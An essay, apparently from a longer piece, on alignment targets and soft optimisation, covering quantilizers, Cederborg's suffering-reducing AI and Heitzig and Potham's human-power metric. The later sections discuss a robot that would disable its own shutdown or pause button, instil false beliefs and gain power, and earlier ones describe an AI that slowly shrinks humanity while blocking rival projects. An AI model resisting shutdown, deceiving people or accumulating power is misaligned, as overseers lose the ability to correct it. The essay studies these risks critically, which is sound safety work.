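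Nesov didn't mention soft optimisation by name, so the connection to his rule is again this text's own. The connection is close, since Gillen's method of deriving q from the proxy's measured error is one way to keep optimisation within the limits of the proxy's accuracy. But the result depends on what the error is measured against. If Bob's team rates test plans only by how much suffering they prevent, the measured error might be 0.005, and the simpler version of the method would set q at 0.1. If the team rated the same plans by everything they care about, the error might be 0.08 and q would be 0.4. The method doesn't determine which of these ratings Bob should use. If the intent itself is mistaken, closing the gap that Maier and colleagues describe between intent and behaviour makes things worse.

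A related proposal depends on the same thing. According to *thinking about maximization and corrigibility*, an AI should take into account that its optimisation is desirable only while it stays within people's model of what is going on. If operators tried to switch such an AI off, it would count this as evidence against continuing, without a long calculation about whether they were right. This would help Bob if he became alarmed in time, but not if his model led him to believe that everything was going well.

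Nesov's rule seems right about how hard to optimise, but Cederborg is right that it doesn't settle what to optimise for. His point about measures that suit every target needs a qualification, though, because softness improves some targets much more than others. With Gans's three outputs, hard optimisation did equally badly under the original proxy and under one that swapped the scores of A and B, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 did much better under the original. Designers who can rely on softness therefore have a reason to prefer a target that goes wrong only at the extremes over one that is slightly wrong everywhere.

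### Reducing suffering, hard and soft

A hard optimiser with Bob's target would kill everyone as soon as it could. Cederborg points out that it would also refuse an offer of resources in return for leaving the solar system alone, because people there would go on suffering. An AI whose only target was making paperclips might accept. Bob's AI is dangerous because its target concerns what happens to people, and a more accurate definition of suffering wouldn't make it any more likely to leave them alone.

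Cederborg also imagined a soft version that follows its designers' wish for it not to optimise too hard. It never deceives anyone and avoids anything people would find alarming. It makes lives longer and more comfortable, and offers a course of guided self-discovery that people find very fulfilling. Most who take the course conclude that it is best to have no more than one child. The course becomes a little more popular each year and, without anyone being forced to do anything, the human population slowly falls to zero.

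A simple calculation (not Cederborg's) shows how the strength of the limit affects such a decline. Suppose ordinary policies leave each generation the same size as the last on average, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and the AI ranks policies higher if they lead to smaller populations, because fewer people means less suffering.

| How the AI chooses policies | Population after 10 generations | After 20 | After 50 |
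|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour (q = 1) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| q = 0.5 in every generation | 67% | 44% | 13% |
| q = 0.1 in every generation | 40% | 16% | 1% |
| q = 0.1 once, for the whole period | 75% | 66% | 51% |

With q = 0.1 throughout, each generation is about 9 per cent smaller than the last. Ordinary policies would produce a fall at least that large about one time in 25, so no single step looks unusual. Limiting the whole plan slows the decline far more than limiting each step, but the population still shrinks.

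Softness therefore replaces a massacre with a gradual change that people might notice and reverse. That is an enormous improvement, and Cederborg's example makes it look smaller than it is by giving the AI a steady long-term aim. A quantilizer that picked a single hospital policy would mostly do what good hospitals already do. But slow harm is easier to miss. The AI in Cederborg's example also blocks other AI projects and dramatic human enhancement, because its designers wanted to avoid sudden change. Blocking these could leave people with fewer ways to change course.

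Cederborg allows that soft optimisation may turn out to be valuable, but argues that it can't make the choice of target irrelevant. If a target influences what happens, a soft push to reduce suffering is better than a soft push to increase it, so the choice matters. If it has no influence, the target is only a slogan. The argument is valid, but it doesn't show how much the choice matters, which depends on how strong the push is and how long it lasts.

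### Modest tasks

One practical response is to give soft optimisers only limited jobs in which ordinary behaviour already often produces good results. Gillen proposed his method with such jobs in mind. He wanted an assistant for alignment research that could run an experiment or solve a mathematical problem without a complete description of human values.

The designers would show the assistant examples of people doing the task well and badly, with a rating for each outcome. The assistant would also learn to be less certain about an outcome the more it differed from these examples. Gillen thinks a system could learn this kind of uncertainty much more easily than human values, because the rule can be very simple. The assistant would then avoid strange outcomes without anyone having to list them.

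The rare-target calculation supports this plan for individual tasks. Competent researchers routinely run successful experiments, so q can stay fairly large. But Gillen hoped that such assistants would eventually help solve alignment more permanently, which nobody has done. *thinking about maximization and corrigibility* doubts that a quantilizer can get from routine experiments to such a solution. Its example is an AI that has to detect computer code for training large language models. The AI may need a component that understands code very well. If the AI builds that component by machine learning, it has moved the maximising into the component instead of removing it.

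*thinking about maximization and corrigibility* also describes the best alignment research as open-ended thinking that safe, limited systems could not replace. That judgement dates from the GPT-4 era and may underestimate what such systems can do now. Hidden maximising is still a worry, though less so if people split the research into tasks themselves and inspect every component.

Modest tasks also postpone the choice of target. In Cederborg's terminology, an AI has an alignment target if it helps decide what its successor will pursue, but not if it only runs experiments or gives people more time. He doubts that limited AI systems would help people much with choosing a target, or give them much time to do it. Gillen's assistant could make a later, more powerful AI safer to build, but people would still have to choose that AI's target.

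### Targets that are acceptable when pursued mildly

If designers choose a broader target, they can ask what would happen if a society slightly favoured it for a long time. A target of helping patients recover does well, because most of the hospitals that are best at this are ones people would like more of. Reducing suffering does well over a year but badly over many generations. Parliamentary CEV does badly as soon as the fanatic's bargain affects ordinary laws.

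This standard is easier to apply than asking whether a target is safe to maximise, because people can look at places that already lean towards the target. It won't reveal harms that appear only after a place has leaned that way for longer than any existing example. It also assumes that the system keeps optimising softly. Because it might not, Cederborg would also want a target that is bearable even when fully achieved.

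Few targets meet both standards, and they tend to be narrow. *thinking about maximization and corrigibility* observes that maximising works well when there is a structural reason why a high score stays good. For example, a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and a chess program can only make chess moves. Softness adds little in such cases. It is most useful where people like what mild pursuit produces but can't vouch for what extreme pursuit would produce, as with the hospital.

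### Human power as the objective

The choice of target would also be easier if the AI didn't have to settle on one account of what people want. Aspiration-based agents partly achieve this by keeping several criteria separate. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead describe a robot that tries to increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have, without guessing what their actual goals are.

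For each person, the robot lists many possible goals and estimates the probability that the person could reach each one. These estimates allow for people's mistakes and for what they believe about one another. The person's power, measured in bits, is

power = log₂ (sum of the squared probabilities).

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results in total, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. So squaring the probabilities gives the robot a reason to make the world more reliable for people.

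The robot combines everyone's power into a single reward for the current moment:

reward = −(sum over all people of 1/X)^1.1,

where X is a person's sum of squared probabilities. If two people each have 1 bit, X is 2 for both and the reward is −(½ + ½)^1.1 = −1. If the robot takes away one person's only choice, that person's X falls to 1. The reward is then below −1, however much power the other person gains. The robot's long-term objective adds up the expected rewards over time, with a discount for later ones.

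This avoids the flaw in the parliamentary version of CEV. The fanatic's goal counts only through the probability that he could achieve it, which lies between 0 and 1 as it does for everyone else, so wanting something crueler doesn't give him a larger share.

The objective is still a single number that may leave something out, so Heitzig and Potham have the robot maximise it softly. The robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to

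(−Q)^(−β),

where Q is the action's long-term value, which is always negative, and β is 5 in their experiment. If two actions have values of −1 and −1.1, the robot picks the better one 62 per cent of the time. If the values are −1 and −10, it does so more than 99.99 per cent of the time. This softness helps against small errors in the metric. But it provides no ceiling like a quantilizer's, and if an error made a harmful action look ten times better than the rest, the robot would almost always choose it unless there were a great many alternatives.

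Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small gridworld in which a locked door separated a person from the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is good evidence that the metric can produce helpful behaviour without a stated goal, but weak evidence about softness, because unlocking the door was helpful however hard the robot optimised.

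The paper's analysis of simple situations suggests more complicated behaviour. The robot would offer people a manageable number of options, about six if people are moderately rational (2 on the paper's scale). It would ask people to confirm an order before acting on it, and would ask twice in one example where people make mistakes 10 per cent of the time. It would also follow social norms that help people achieve their goals.

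The same incentives could lead the AI to give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs helped them cooperate. The AI would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help if anyone pressed it. It might even disable its pause button if it considered itself very helpful. It might also gain more power than the people it served.

Heitzig and Potham find it unclear whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also calls it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if human power grows too. This defence assumes that the metric is right. If the metric leaves out the value of being told the truth or of being able to stop a machine, these effects are examples of Goodhart's law. The robot might also overestimate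 how helpful it is, which is when people would most need the pause button. Heitzig and Potham themselves ask for thorough, independent attempts to find faults in the approach, including world models that are convenient but wrong.

### Restraint as the aim

Some people would give up the search for a target that deserves to shape the whole future. They think AI safety should aim for restraint instead of alignment (here, giving an AI the same goals as its operators). A restrained AI doesn't pursue anything without limit, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. It could have the goal of finding a cure for a cancer, but not of maximising profit. Such an AI might be built as a soft optimiser, a satisficer or a low-impact agent.

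The argument compares two imaginary worlds. In one, every AI is aligned with somebody, but its goals may be unlimited. The AI with the most far-reaching goals probably takes over, and a single set of values governs the future. For most people these will be someone else's values, and hard optimisation will magnify every difference from their own. Even the winners may regret this, because few people today can be confident that their moral views deserve to last for ever. The economist Robin Hanson asks whether people aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't try to impose their values on the future.

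In the other world, nobody has solved alignment, but no AI has unlimited goals. Taking over would do little to help an AI achieve what it was built for, so many groups still share influence and values can keep changing. Technology probably advances more slowly, which supporters of restraint see as an advantage.

Restraint makes the choice of target less important by reducing what any one target controls. It also fits better with soft optimisation than CEV does, because a limited goal seldom needs a very small q. But it requires nearly everyone to cooperate, because a single unrestrained AI could take over. Supporters concede that preventing this would probably take a larger number of systems if they were restrained than if they were aligned. Companies may also prefer a system that always looks for more profit, although many customers have only limited tasks for an AI to do.

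The line between limited and unlimited goals is also hard to draw. One critic imagines two AIs, one told to write a detailed plan for maximising profit and the other to carry out the plan in a certain file. Each has a task it can finish, but together they pursue profit without limit. The critic also imagines a plan to earn exactly 10¹⁰⁰ dollars, a limit far beyond what the world could supply. Supporters of restraint would therefore have to judge whole systems of AIs, as well as the size and wording of each task.
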